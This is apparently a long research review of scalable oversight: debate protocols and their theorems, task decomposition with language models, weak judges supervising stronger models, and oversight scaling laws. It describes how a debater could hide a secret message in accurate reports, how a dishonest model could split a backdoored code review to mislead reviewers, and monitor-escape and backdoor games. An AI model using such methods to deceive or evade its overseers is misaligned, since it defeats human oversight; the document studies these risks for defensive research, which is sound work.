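If she can cite only 50 studies out of 99, one bad study is enough to overturn the claim. Then ρ is 50, and the same 1% doubts could add up to a 50% chance that she is wrong. If all 100 steps in a chain have to be right, as in the obfuscated argument, ρ is 100, and the conclusion could be certainly false even with only 1% doubt about each step.

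A dishonest Bob can exploit this. Suppose all 100 steps are correct and Alice is telling the truth. Bob can still claim that exactly one step is wrong and give each a 99% chance of being correct. Alice can prove that any step is correct, but this shows that Bob's estimate was off by only one percentage point. So when an honest Alice has only a fragile argument, the rules give her too little reward, and the protocol in effect rejects her answer. Brown-Cohen and colleagues accept this because the protocol can't distinguish a true answer with a fragile argument from a false answer. Lying with a fragile argument still isn't rewarded, so fragile arguments make the method less useful but not less safe.

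They prove two main results, in which *d* is the number of levels:

- If Alice is honest, has a stable argument, and can answer every subclaim in it correctly, her average score is at least 1/ρ^(*d*+1), whatever Bob does.
- Whatever Alice does, there is a strategy for Bob that holds her average score to about 1/ρ^(*d*+1) multiplied by the share of questions she answers correctly.

Together these mean that Alice does best by answering correctly. Bob needs more computation than Alice to carry out his strategy, and the extra amount grows very quickly with *q*, the number of subclaims per level. It includes a factor of 2^(3*q*), which is 512 for three subclaims and about a billion for ten. Arguments therefore have to branch narrowly, so a chain of 100 steps would need several levels.

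Another weakness of the second result is that it gives no usable way to find a good strategy for Bob. Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that one exists by describing a procedure for constructing it, but nobody can run the procedure because it needs the correct answers at every stage. Whether ordinary training would find such a strategy is an open question. They suggest updating Bob several times for each update to Alice, so that Alice always faces an opponent who has adapted to her.

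The theorem also requires nearly every question to have a stable argument. With ρ at 4 and three levels, it guarantees that Alice answers at least 95% of questions correctly only if no more than about one question in 25,600 lacks such an argument. Any realistic set of training questions would presumably contain more exceptions.

The first preprint's definition of stability caused a mistake in its main theorem. Lijie Chen, Jiawei Li and Zhiyang Xun, who weren't on the original team, found and fixed the mistake and became co-authors. The corrected version is from July 2026. Outsiders read the proof closely enough to find the error, which is encouraging, but the episode also suggests waiting for that kind of scrutiny before relying on a new theorem in this area.

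### A simpler protocol, and a limit on all of them

The same three researchers and Brown-Cohen then found a simpler method. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) describes a protocol in which Alice splits her claim into subclaims and says which are true. Bob first checks whether the argument is too fragile, and if it is, Alice loses at once. Otherwise he picks a subclaim at random, giving more weight to those that matter more, and the debate continues with that one. At the end, a person decides whether Alice's last claim is true.

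Bob picks one of the 60 favourable studies at random. If Alice's majority is false, at least 15 of the 60 must be wrong, so he catches her at least a quarter of the time without needing to know which studies are bad. After *d* levels, he catches a false answer with a probability of at least 1/ρ^*d*, and he can repeat the debate as often as he likes.

The table shows how many separate debates are needed for a 95% chance of catching a false answer if the liar spreads the errors as thinly as possible.

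| Argument | ρ | One level | Three levels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 of 90 studies | 4 | 11 | about 190 |
| 50 of 99 studies | 50 | 149 | about 374,000 |
| Chain of 100 steps | 100 | 299 | about 3 million |

The protocol works for exactly the same class of stable problems as prover-estimator debate, but its guarantee is stronger in two ways. It applies to every individual question instead of to an average over many. It also makes honesty a dominant strategy, meaning that each debater does best by being honest whatever the other does. In prover-estimator debate, Bob's best strategy depends on Alice's, possibly in a complicated way, so Li and colleagues expect the new version to be easier to train.

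They also prove that if people can only ask for human judgments, and can't look inside the process that produces them, any protocol needs a number of judgments that grows like ρ^*d*. So no other protocol could do much better than the 3 million in the bottom right corner of the table. When every step in a long chain has to be right, people have to check about as many steps as the chain has.

In computer science, researchers have sometimes overcome limits like this by using the internal structure of whatever answers the questions. Li and colleagues think this is implausible for human judgment, since it would mean reading the code that a person runs on. They see more hope in exploiting the limits on a lying debater's computation, which is also bounded.

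Theorists have narrowed the obfuscated arguments problem but not solved it. Debate can work efficiently where many pieces of evidence independently support a conclusion, as in much of medicine or social science, but not for long chains of reasoning such as mathematical proofs. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest checking those chains with a program like Lean and using debate for the rest. That would cover many questions, but not those that depend on long informal chains, such as an argument that a piece of software has no hidden back door, where every part has to be safe and no program can check them all.

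### Hidden messages in accurate reports

These theorems all concern whether the judge reaches the right verdict. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* deals with what else the judge might come to believe during the debate. A debater who has to show that a bridge is unsafe can usually choose among many true pieces of evidence. By choosing evidence of rust and missed inspections, the debater can also suggest that the owners neglected the bridge, an unrequested claim that nobody will check.

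The researchers prove a version of this for doubly-efficient debate. Alice wants to reveal a secret "yes" or "no", so she shifts every probability she reports slightly up for "yes" or slightly down for "no". If the shifts are small enough, Bob has no grounds to object, and her chance of winning hardly changes. The theorem covers shifts of at most about 0.04 percentage points. But the information adds up in proportion to the number of steps, so a reader of the transcript could learn the secret over a few million steps.

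This shows that accurate reports and a correct verdict can still carry a hidden message, but not that the message would change anyone's mind. The authors studied the problem because selecting and framing evidence might steer a judge, but they didn't measure that effect. They also propose a partial remedy, in which Bob can object to a run of reports that all lean the same way. This catches smaller shifts, but the judge has to check more steps.

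A hidden message matters most when the reader is another copy of the same model, or when the judge will later make related decisions. In either case, a developer who measured only the accuracy of verdicts would miss the message.

### Debaters who have to learn what convinces the judge

A proof that Alice has a winning strategy doesn't provide a way to train a model that finds it. Lechner, Pathak and colleagues (2026) argue in *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* that theorists have mostly ignored this problem, although debate is meant to be a training method. They also doubt that AI systems will surpass people mainly through raw computation. When a model seems to solve problems that are impossibly hard in general, as AlphaFold does when it predicts protein shapes, they think it has probably learned something about the cases that occur in nature. This view fits Barnes and Christiano's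 distinction between reasoning and learned patterns.

In their model, the debaters start without knowing the judge's standards. They answer one question after another, see only the verdict on each debate, and try to make as few mistakes as possible. The researchers construct cases in which competing debaters never learn the right answers, while cooperating debaters learn them after a fixed number of mistakes.

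This result is a problem for the usual view that competition produces honesty. But cooperation can't replace competition, because it assumes that both debaters want to find the truth, and people turned to debate because they couldn't assume that. The result is less a reason to drop competition than evidence that winning debates and learning the truth are different goals.

Lechner and colleagues' second result is that a judge's errors can multiply the mistakes of a learner trained on debates, whereas in ordinary learning of this kind a few wrong labels cause only a few extra mistakes. They construct problems that a learner could master with *m* mistakes if the judge were always right. If the judge gets *k* debates wrong, any learner makes a number of mistakes that grows with *m* × *k*. So on a problem that would otherwise take ten mistakes, each wrong verdict can add roughly ten more. The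 researchers designed these problems as worst cases, and typical problems may be affected much less.

### When most people make the same mistake

*Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (Zhang, Foster and Sedoc, 2026) also allows for human mistakes. In its setting, one model defends a claim and a person checks parts of it. Each extra check makes a false claim less likely to pass, but it also gives the person another chance to reject a true claim by mistake. Whether any number of checks is good enough depends on how much each one reveals.

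Small checks are valuable when a mistake anywhere is likely to show up in any one of them. For example, a person can check the product of two large tables of numbers without repeating the full multiplication, using a much shorter calculation with random numbers that exposes a wrong product at least half the time. Five such checks let a wrong product through at most once in 32 times. If the person makes a slip in 1% of checks (an invented figure), a correct product still passes all five 95% of the time. Few real arguments spread their mistakes this way. In a 100-step argument with one faulty step, checking a random step exposes the error only one time in 100.

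Zhang and colleagues need someone to supply a limit on how often the person errs, and it has to hold whatever the model does. Such a limit is hard to guarantee when most people make the same mistake. Suppose each judge has a 70% chance of being right about a claim, and their errors are unrelated. A majority of 11 judges will be right 92% of the time. But if 70% of people share a misconception about the claim, a majority of 11 will be right only 8% of the time, and adding judges lowers that chance further.

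A debater trained to win would look for claims that human judges commonly get wrong. The debater who builds the argument has a lot of influence over which claims end up at the bottom of the tree, so debates could keep ending on such claims even if people share misconceptions about only one topic in a thousand. The theorems on prover-estimator debate and its successor treat whatever the human judge says at the bottom as the truth. A common misconception therefore counts as correct, and a system that exploits it counts as playing perfectly. Brown-Cohen and colleagues say that future protocols need to address systematic human error.

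### What a funder would be buying

In 2025, researchers at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, sketched a safety case based on debate. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. The sketch connects a model's success in debates to its honesty, and it combines theorems with experiments. At least five things are still missing:

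- evidence that training leads debaters to the strategies in the theorems
- evidence that the questions that matter have stable arguments, and that models can find them
- a way to deal with systematic human error
- a way to stop debaters from hiding information in their subclaims
- a reason to expect that a model trained in debates stays honest afterwards, when it simply states its answers and nobody argues back

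Irving, who helped write both the sketch and the paper on prover-estimator debate, doesn't claim otherwise. He and his co-authors mention human error and hidden information as gaps and add that the sketch has "a lot more holes to fill".

Funders of this work are therefore paying for theorems whose assumptions nobody has tested. A Coefficient Giving grant has already supported Li's work on both protocols. The theorems can still be worth the money. Before 2025, researchers could only say that some arguments were too long and fragile to trust, and now there is a number that measures how fragile they are. The proof that no protocol can beat ρ^*d* also gives funders a reason not to pay for another protocol of the same type.

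The cheapest useful next step may be to measure ρ on real questions. Researchers could collect a few hundred questions of the kind that overseers of AI systems will face, such as whether a code change is safe or whether an experiment supports its conclusion. Experts or current models would write the best arguments they could, and the researchers would work out how many parts of each argument would have to be wrong to overturn its conclusion. This doesn't require training any debaters. Researchers would still need experiments in which models debate each other to find out whether training works, but the results are hard to interpret without knowing whether the questions have stable arguments. If most important questions have only fragile arguments, debate will reject too many honest answers to be of much use, and proving more theorems about stable arguments won't change that.

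## Dividing tasks among language models

Since Ought's experiments with people, language models have become good and cheap enough for researchers to run tasks divided into thousands or even millions of pieces. Researchers can now test whether work can be divided into pieces that need little context, and whether doing each piece well produces a good overall result.

### Summarising books in pieces

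An early large test came from a team at OpenAI that Christiano managed with Jan Leike. Wu, Ouyang and colleagues (2021), in *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback*, trained versions of GPT-3 to summarise whole novels. GPT-3 could take in only 2,048 tokens at once (a token is a short piece of text, on average about three quarters of a word), so it could never see more than a few pages. The procedure was:

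1. A program cuts the book into passages of about 600 tokens. An average book has around 200 of them.
2. The model summarises each passage in at most 128 tokens.
3. The model then summarises 10 to 13 of those summaries together, and repeats this on the results until one summary of the whole book is left.

The researchers also gave the model context by showing it as many of its earlier summaries as would fit. People trained the model by writing example summaries and by choosing the better of two that it had written. They could do this without reading the whole book. Reading it and writing a summary would have taken them more than 12 hours and another hour respectively, while a single piece of the divided task took less than a fiftieth of the total time.

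For the final test, two people read each of 40 popular books from 2020 and rated summaries from 1 to 7. The best model got a 6 for just over 5% of its summaries and a 5 for just over 15%. A few were as good as some human summaries, but the average was much worse. The whole-book summaries also scored lower than the summaries of individual pieces, because mistakes from every level below carried over into them.

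Some of these mistakes came from dividing the task. In one passage of *Pride and Prejudice*, someone asks for the heroine's hand. He wants a dance, but this is clear only from the rest of the chapter. The model saw only the passage and reported a marriage proposal. Training could even reward a higher-level summary for repeating such a mistake, because people judged each summary only against the text the model had received, which would already include the mistake.

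Summaries can also lose information that is spread across many small details. Wu and colleagues give the example of a love or resentment that builds up through details too minor to include in any chapter summary. The finished summary would omit one of the book's main themes, even if every chapter summary was reasonable. Ought's judges had a similar problem with evidence scattered across a film review. One summary of Barack Obama's memoir *A Promised Land* never mentioned that he became president. Readers most often complained that the model confused characters and attributed actions to the wrong people.

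A novel no longer needs to be divided this way. Two hundred passages of 600 tokens come to 120,000 tokens, and GPT-5 can take in 272,000. But the same problem returns with material too long for the larger window. At each level, the model shortened the text by a factor of about five to ten, so it had to discard at least 80% before anyone knew what would matter later. Wu and colleagues thought it would help to let people consult the original when summaries were confusing or contradictory. A reader who became suspicious could catch the marriage proposal this way, but would have no reason to suspect that a theme was missing.

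### Answering subquestions in separate contexts

Two years later, *Question Decomposition Improves the Faithfulness of Model-Generated Reasoning* (Radhakrishnan, Nguyen and colleagues at Anthropic, 2023) examined whether dividing a question into parts makes a model's stated reasoning more faithful. The paper compared three ways of answering questions, such as whether the cartoon dog Scooby-Doo could fit in a kangaroo's pouch.

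- With *chain of thought*, the model writes out its reasoning step by step and then answers.
- With *chain-of-thought decomposition*, the model writes subquestions, such as how big a Great Dane is and how big a pouch is, and answers them in the same text.
- With *factored decomposition*, the model writes the subquestions, but answers each one in a fresh context that contains neither the original question nor the other subquestions. It then sees all the answers together and gives a final one.

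The researchers tested one model, a relative of Claude 1.3, on 1,200 multiple-choice questions from four collections. They measured faithfulness indirectly because nobody can observe a model's true reasoning to compare it with what the model wrote. They cut the written reasoning short to see how much of it the model needed to reach the same answer. They also inserted a mistake into one step, let the model continue from there, and checked whether its answer changed. If a model keeps its answer despite such changes, the written reasoning probably didn't produce it.

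A third measure used misleading prompts. In one version, the user suggested a wrong answer. In the other, the correct answer to every worked example was "A". Neither influence appeared in the reasoning the researchers checked, so a fall in accuracy meant that something unstated had affected the model's answers.

| Measure | Chain of thought | Chain-of-thought decomposition | Factored decomposition |
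|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 86.0% | 85.6% | 81.8% |
| Sensitivity to cutting the reasoning short (higher is more faithful) | 10.8 | 11.7 | 20.5 |
| Answers that changed after an inserted mistake | 9.6% | 28.7% | 33.6% |
| Change in accuracy when the user suggested a wrong answer | −21.3 points | −29.1 points | −9.2 points |
| Change in accuracy when every example's answer was "A" | −1.2 points | −2.8 points | +2.1 points |

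Writing subquestions reduced accuracy by almost nothing, but answering them separately reduced it by about four points. Factored decomposition was still more accurate than having the same model answer directly after seeing worked examples, a method that was right 79.7% of the time. Some of the loss came from subquestions that made no sense out of context. When one of these got no useful answer, the model sometimes repeated it unchanged.

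In return, the user's suggestion had much less influence. This makes sense because the model answering a question about the size of a pouch never sees what the user believes. The suggestion still reaches the model that writes the subquestions and combines the answers, which may be why accuracy fell at all. The results for the examples whose answer was always "A" were too similar to favour any method, and Radhakrishnan and colleagues attributed the two-point gain to noise.

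When an answer depends on every reasoning step, a mistake in one step is more likely to make the answer wrong. When researchers inserted mistakes into its chain of thought, the model kept its answer about nine times in ten. This makes the written reasoning a poor guide to how the model decided, but it is useful when a step contains an accidental error. A faithful system therefore needs more reliable individual steps.

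### How errors add up

A model working through 100 steps has the same trouble as the judges of a 100-step argument. If it gets each step wrong 1% of the time, independently, it gets them all right only 37% of the time. Now suppose three copies of the model attempt each step and the majority decides. The majority is wrong only if at least two copies are wrong, which happens with a probability of

3 × 0.01² × 0.99 + 0.01³ ≈ 0.0003.

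The chance of getting all 100 steps right is then about 0.9997¹⁰⁰, or 97%. Voting works this well only because the task is divided. If three copies each did the whole task and compared results, at least two would be right only about 30% of the time.

The calculation also assumes that the copies make mistakes independently. But copies of one model share the same training and prompt, so they may all get some of the same steps wrong. The next table keeps the overall error rate at 1% per step but varies the share from steps that every copy gets wrong.

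| Share of errors common to all copies | All 100 steps right, three votes per step | All 100 steps right, eleven votes per step |
|---|---|---|
| None | 97% | nearly 100% |
| One in ten | 88% | 90% |
| Half | 60% | 61% |
| All | 37% | 37% |

When copies of a model share errors, extra votes quickly stop helping, and the problem is worse on longer tasks. Suppose each copy gets 1% of steps wrong and one in ten of those errors is shared by every copy. Then every copy fails on one step in a thousand, and a task with 1,000 steps can succeed at most 37% of the time, however many votes it uses. To predict whether a long task will work, a developer therefore needs to know the error rate on the worst steps as well as the average.

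### A million steps without an error

In *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), mostly from the technology company Cognizant, used voting to complete a task of more than a million steps without a mistake. The task was the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves a stack of different-sized disks from one of three pegs to another, one disk at a time, without ever putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, this takes 2²⁰ − 1, or 1,048,575, moves (Cognizant, 2025). In earlier tests, leading models that tried to write out the whole solution usually failed beyond five or six disks.

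Meyerson and colleagues used a separate model call for each move. The prompt contained the rules, the previous move, the current position of the disks, and a strategy. The strategy was to move the smallest disk one peg clockwise if the previous move hadn't involved it, and otherwise to make the only legal move that didn't involve it. The model had to reply with the next move and the resulting position, which went into the prompt for the next call.

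For every move, the system collected answers until one was ahead of every other by *k* votes. Suppose each answer is right with probability *p*, and in the worst case all wrong answers agree with each other. The right answer then wins the vote with probability

1 / (1 + ((1 − *p*)/*p*)^*k*),

and raising this to the power of the number of steps gives the chance of a perfect run. The lead needed for at least a 95% chance over 1,048,575 steps is surprisingly small:

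| Error rate per answer | Lead needed | Chance of a perfect run with that lead |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 3 votes | 99.9% |
| 1% | 4 votes | 98.9% |
| 10% | 8 votes | 97.6% |

The required lead grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps, so the total cost rises slightly faster than the task's length. Meyerson and colleagues used a lead of three, which meant paying for more than three million answers. They used gpt-4.1-mini, a small, cheap model. A more advanced reasoning model would have cost more for this task even if it never made a mistake, because its price per answer is higher.

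Their formulas also show why they divided the task so finely. With a 1% error rate per move, assigning 100 moves to each call would roughly double the cost, and assigning 1,000 would multiply it by about 17,000. A call would get 1,000 moves in a row right only about once in 23,000 attempts, so the system would discard almost all the output it paid for.

To check for shared errors, the researchers ran the model twice on 10,000 randomly chosen steps and found no step that it got wrong both times. In the full run, however, the first two answers to a step were both wrong more often than independent errors would explain. The system reduced these shared errors by discarding any answer that was longer than 750 tokens or in the wrong format, since such answers were often a sign that the model's reasoning had gone wrong. Roughly one in ten answers longer than about 700 tokens was wrong, compared with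 about one in a thousand shorter answers.

One step still took 18 votes. In sample wrong answers, the model had read the list of disks on a peg from the wrong end, so it tried to put disk 13 on top of disk 2. These answers agreed on the move but recorded the resulting position in two different ways, and because the system counted only exact matches, their votes were split. When the researchers later drew more samples, the right answer kept pulling ahead, so not every copy of the model got this step wrong. If every copy had got even one of the million steps wrong, the whole run would have failed.

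This experiment shows that errors need not accumulate over a very long task, which settles an important practical question. It provides much less evidence about whether hard problems can be divided. The researchers supplied both the division and the strategy, and each step had one correct answer that a short program could calculate. They chose this setup to study how well models carry out a plan separately from how well they devise one. Following the two rules correctly always solves the puzzle, so correct steps were certain to add up to a correct solution.

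The puzzle is also a long, fragile chain of the kind that debate can't settle without about as many checks as there are steps. Meyerson and colleagues in effect checked every step several times, which was affordable because models did the checking. That works when random slips are the only concern. A supervisor who doesn't trust the model would need some other checker, and a million human judgments would cost far more.

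### Models that choose their own divisions

Meyerson and colleagues also ran a small test in which gpt-4.1-mini divided the task itself. Some copies proposed ways to split a multiplication into two simpler problems and combine the answers, and other copies voted on the proposals. With enough votes, the system solved every multiplication of two five-digit numbers and 95% of those with six-digit numbers. This is a step towards the full tree that Stuhlmüller described, although schools already teach good ways to divide a multiplication.

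A more general method, the recursive language model, stores a long text in a programming environment instead of in the model's prompt (Zhang, Kraska and Khattab, *Recursive Language Models*, 2025). The main model sees only basic information, such as the text's length and a short opening extract. It writes code to search the text or split it up, and the code can send pieces to other copies of a model. A short program can therefore start thousands of subtasks without the main model having to write out each one.

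The researchers varied how many levels of copies the main model could use. With zero levels, it could write code but not delegate, while with three, the copies could divide their own pieces further. In the following results, GPT-5 was the main model and the cheaper GPT-5-mini handled the pieces.

| Task | GPT-5 alone | Code, no copies | One level of copies | Three levels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions about a large body of code | 24.0 | 58.0 | 62.0 | 58.0 |
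| Questions that combine facts from 1,000 documents | 0.0 | 88.0 | 91.3 | 92.0 |
| Labelling nearly every entry in a list and combining the labels | 44.0 | 36.0 | 56.0 | 58.0 |
| Finding pairs of entries that meet a condition | 0.1 | 43.9 | 58.0 | 76.0 |

(GPT-5 scored zero on the documents because they were too long for it to read.)

On the first two tasks, nearly all of the improvement came from letting the model search the text with code, and delegation added little. Delegation helped a lot on the last two, where almost every entry matters. The pairs task is the only one on which GPT-5's scores rose substantially from one level to three. Ought had hoped accuracy would rise with depth in this way, but for judging arguments rather than sorting a list. The pairs task has only 20 questions and the labelling task only 50, so small differences between columns mean little.

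Extra levels did not help every model. On questions about code, the open model Qwen3-Coder scored 66 with no copies and 44 with three levels. Zhang and colleagues found that the model often made errors in the code it wrote, and that its copies made the same kinds of errors when they could write code too. Extra levels help only if the model dividing the work at each level does it well.

The clearest evidence on choosing how to divide a task comes from tests on difficult problems made up of linked subproblems. Researchers tested GPT-5.2 alone, then as a recursive model that chose its own divisions, and finally with hints about how to divide the problems.

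| Percentage solved | Maths | Computer science | Chemistry | Logic | Chess | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 alone | 26.0 | 40.4 | 37.0 | 53.6 | 36.6 | 38.7 |
| Chooses its own divisions | 5.6 | 11.0 | 50.0 | 86.7 | 93.0 | 50.6 |
| With hints on dividing | 32.0 | 46.0 | 52.0 | 99.0 | 99.0 | 65.6 |

The results varied widely by subject, which the overall score doesn't show. The model improved enormously in logic and chess, probably in part because it could write programs to work through the possibilities. But in maths and computer science, it did far worse than if it had simply answered the question. Hints about how to divide the work turned these losses into modest gains.

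This supports Wentworth's view that finding a good division is often the hard part. The model could evidently do the pieces, since it solved many more problems once it had hints about what they were. But the hints also show that people can sometimes find a good way to divide a whole class of problems and pass it on, as Saunders proposed doing with a manual.

Training may be another way to teach models to divide tasks. Zhang and colleagues trained a small model on 1,000 examples of a larger one dividing tasks, and its scores as a recursive model rose by a median of 28% on tasks unrelated to the examples. *Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain* (2026) also treats recursion as a skill for models to learn. In its set-up, the model opens a new context for a subproblem, sees only that context while working on it, and returns only the answer. This keeps each step simple, but if the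 answer leaves out something important, the step above never receives it, as happened with the book summaries.

### Which tasks divide reliably

Current models can reliably carry out a long procedure that someone has already specified, if they usually get each step right and don't all fail at the same one. They can also find and combine facts from collections of documents too large to read at once, and were about 90% accurate at this in Zhang and colleagues' tests. Dividing other tasks has improved models' performance without making it reliable. GPT-5's best score for labelling a list was only 58, and performance on hard maths depended on someone else's advice about how to divide the problems.

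Researchers can mark the answers to all of these tasks. Zhang and colleagues describe tests on harder and more natural tasks as highly underexplored. Summarizing books is closer to the open-ended work for which people need scalable oversight, and dividing that task lost important information. A current model would surely write better summaries than the 2021 model did, but higher scores on lists and puzzles don't show whether it would also divide a climate policy or a security audit without losing important information.

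Dividing a question may also fail when the material is deceptive. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5-mini split questions into subtasks and pass the ones it was unsure about to people. On questions where the model had low confidence, this raised human accuracy by 25 points for reading comprehension and by 10 for factual searches. It made no difference on three sets of questions about detecting deception. They suspect that the subtasks covered what a conversation was about rather than whether someone in it was being deceptive. The comparison used only 191 questions, with roughly ten from each deception set, so it could easily have missed a modest benefit.

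In that study, the deception was in the material, and the model that divided the questions was presumably trying to help. None of these experiments tests faithfulness to the whole when the model itself tries to deceive. Radhakrishnan and colleagues came closest when they had a user suggest wrong answers, but the misleading information still came from outside the model.

Meyerson and colleagues argue that dividing work should make deception harder, because a model call that sees only one small step has little opportunity to do harm and separate calls can't easily coordinate. This is plausible for the Towers of Hanoi, where the researchers wrote every prompt. But voting gives little protection against a model that deliberately gives the same wrong answer whenever it sees a certain pattern, because every copy will give that answer without needing to communicate. And if a model decides how to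 divide the task, at least one copy sees all of it.

Suppose a company asks a model to review a software change that contains a hidden back door. One file lets anyone log in to an account without a password if it is marked as a test account. Another lets users edit their own account settings, including whether the account is marked as a test account. A dishonest model could give each file to a separate reviewer. The first would report that only test accounts can skip the password, and the second would report that users can change only their own accounts. Both reports would be right, and the company would conclude that the change was safe. An honest division would include the question of who can mark an account as a test account.

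Researchers could test this by telling one model to divide such reviews honestly and another to divide them so that every subquestion has a harmless and correct answer but the overall verdict is wrong. A checker would see only the subquestions and answers, and would have to say which reviews left something out. Because the researchers would have planted the back doors themselves, they could measure how often the dishonest divisions succeed. They could also see whether the checker does better after an opposing model adds one subquestion.

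## Weaker judges supervising stronger models

Nobody can yet test oversight on a system that knows more than any person, but researchers can create a smaller gap between judge and model. They choose questions whose answers they know and use a judge with less information or ability than the model. Then they count how often the judge is right with and without a method such as debate.

### Creating a gap on purpose

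Ought's reading game hid most of a review from the judge, and later researchers did the same with short stories. *Empirical Progress on Debate*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, describes the usual set-up. Two debaters read a story of 5,000 to 8,000 words, which the judge never sees, and argue for different answers to a question about it. They can show the judge quotations that are guaranteed to be genuine. A judge who guesses at random is right half the time.

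The usual comparison is consultancy, in which a single adviser who has read the story argues for one answer, which is wrong half the time. Consultancy represents ordinary training on human approval, where the judge hears only from the model being evaluated.

Researchers can also show the judge everything and create the gap by using a weaker model as the judge. This is closer to reviewing code, where nothing is hidden but the reviewer may not be good enough to find the mistake.

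To measure how much a debate helps judges, we need to know how accurate they would be without it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that judges are right 75% of the time after a debate, while people who have read the story are right 90% of the time. If the judges would have been right 60% of the time alone, the debate closed half the gap between them and the readers, but if they would have been right 75% of the time anyway, it didn't improve their accuracy.

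Both designs reproduce the central difficulty of oversight, which is that the judge can't fully check a claim made by someone who knows more. In other ways, the tests are probably too easy:

- A judge who hasn't read a story could understand any page of it, so one good quotation can settle the question. A future system might rely on ideas that the judge couldn't grasp in the time available.
- A weaker model usually has a similar design and similar training data to the model it judges. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, warn that oversight may fail in different ways when people supervise a superhuman system.
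- Researchers who know the answers can adjust their prompts until a method works. Nobody can do this when the answers are unknown.

Kenton and colleagues also argue that the tests should be taken seriously because developers may use each generation of models to judge the next. The gap between judge and model would then be much like the one in the experiments.

### From stories to code

In 2022, Alicia Parrish and colleagues found that neither one-turn nor two-turn debates significantly improved judges' accuracy on reading questions. In 2023, Julian Michael and colleagues found that debate helped judges when the debaters were skilled humans, but not when they were GPT-4. Akbir Khan and colleagues then reported gains with model debaters in 2024.

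The experiments by Michael and Khan hid the text from the judge. Kenton and colleagues tested debate without hidden information that same year, with mixed results. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) points out that debate's advantage in reading experiments also shrinks when the judge can see the passage. This suggests that the debaters helped partly by finding the relevant passage, which a good search tool might do as well.

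Training models to debate also took a while to show results. Ansh Radhakrishnan's project, described in *Anthropic Fall 2023 Debate Progress Update*, didn't significantly improve judges' accuracy. Arnesen, Rein and Michael reported the first such improvement in *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024).

### When a critic helps

Elasky and colleagues, whose work Coefficient Giving supported, tested debate with no hidden information. One model answers a problem and argues for its answer. A second copy of the model, the critic, decides whether to agree and argues for its position. A weaker model then judges whether the answer is right. The baseline is a fairer form of consultancy, in which the answering model defends its own answer without a critic. No model has to argue for a position it judges to be wrong.

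The tests used 976 programming problems and 120 visual logic puzzles. The researchers scored judges by macro-F1, which averages how well a judge identifies correct answers and how well it identifies incorrect ones. If 70% of answers are right, a judge that approves everything is 70% accurate but has a macro-F1 of about 41%.

| Task | Answering model and critic | Judge | Solved alone (model, judge) | Change in judge's score with a critic |
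|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code | Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | 74%, 65% | +7.3 or +14.0 points, depending on the prompt |
| Code | gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | 68%, 59% | +1.4 (not significant) |
| Code | Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | 65%, 52% | −0.2 (not significant) |
| Logic | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | 63%, 13% | +14.0 |
| Logic | Opus 4.6 | Opus 4.5 | 61%, 29% | +15.7 |

In the three pairs where debate helped, judges approved wrong answers 7 to 10 percentage points less often and rejected right answers about as often as before. For training, reducing mistaken approvals is more valuable than reducing mistaken rejections, because approving a wrong answer teaches the model to produce more answers like it.

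In the other two pairs, the critic was no better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, so it had nothing to add. The judges also became less careful when they had a critic. In a sample of correct verdicts that Elasky and colleagues reviewed, gpt-oss-20B had done its own checking in 67% to 82% of cases without a critic, but in only 16% to 31% with one, where it mostly summarised what the two sides had claimed.

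The researchers conclude that debate helps if the critic is better than the judge and the judge checks the critic's claims. But neither condition was met in either unsuccessful pair, so the experiment can't show which one mattered. *When does debate help a weak judge?*, a post the same researchers updated in June 2026, instead says that the judge must be above some threshold of ability. Their paper found that the judge's raw ability didn't predict the result, but five pairs are too few to settle this.

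A bigger problem with treating these gains as evidence for oversight is that a developer who trusted the critic could have skipped the judge and asked the critic for a verdict. In the successful pairs, the judge's score ended up within three points of the critic's own. The judge becomes necessary when the critic might be lying, but these critics were not trained to win and were free to agree with a correct answer. The experiment shows that a weak judge can make use of an honest expert, which is a useful first step but falls well short of what debate is meant to achieve.

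### What happens as the gap grows

Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, measured how the chance of successful oversight depends on the difference in ability. They had language models play four games in which an overseer tries to stop an opponent from getting away with something:

- In Debate, a judge hears two debaters and picks an answer.
- In Mafia, five villagers try to work out which player is secretly eliminating them.
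- In Backdoor Code, a reviewer looks for harmful behaviour that another model has hidden in a program.
- In Wargames, a monitor tries to stop an AI from escaping a fictional company, and a third model narrates the story and decides who won.

Engels and colleagues measured general ability using ratings from Chatbot Arena, where people compare models' answers. As in chess, a model with a 400-point lead should win about ten comparisons out of eleven. At that gap, they estimate that oversight succeeds 51.7% of the time in Debate, 13.5% in Mafia, 10.0% in Backdoor Code and 9.4% in Wargames.

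Debate's figure is far higher than the other three, but it is 1.7 points above chance, since a judge who tosses a coin is right half the time. In the other games, a random player almost never wins, so comparing Debate's figure with theirs is little help in judging which method is best. All four figures are also extrapolated from straight lines fitted to the results, rather than observed win rates. In the actual Backdoor Code games, even the strongest attackers didn't significantly exceed a 50% success rate against the weakest reviewers.

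On questions from TruthfulQA, a test built around common human misconceptions, stronger judges did better, and stronger debaters didn't fool them more often, presumably because making both debaters stronger helps the honest and dishonest sides equally. That result is reassuring, but Arnesen and colleagues had expected more. They reasoned that judgments should become more accurate as debaters improve, if models get better at refuting arguments as fast as they get better at making them. That didn't happen in these games. On another set of questions, stronger judges did hardly any better.

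In Backdoor Code, greater capability helped attackers more than it helped reviewers. This was because more capable attackers were more likely to write a back door that worked, not because they were better at hiding it.

Engels and colleagues also studied whether a chain of overseers could supervise a model too strong for one overseer to supervise alone. A trusted model oversees a slightly stronger one, which then oversees a stronger one still. The chain works only if every step does, so its chance of success is the product of each step's chance of success.

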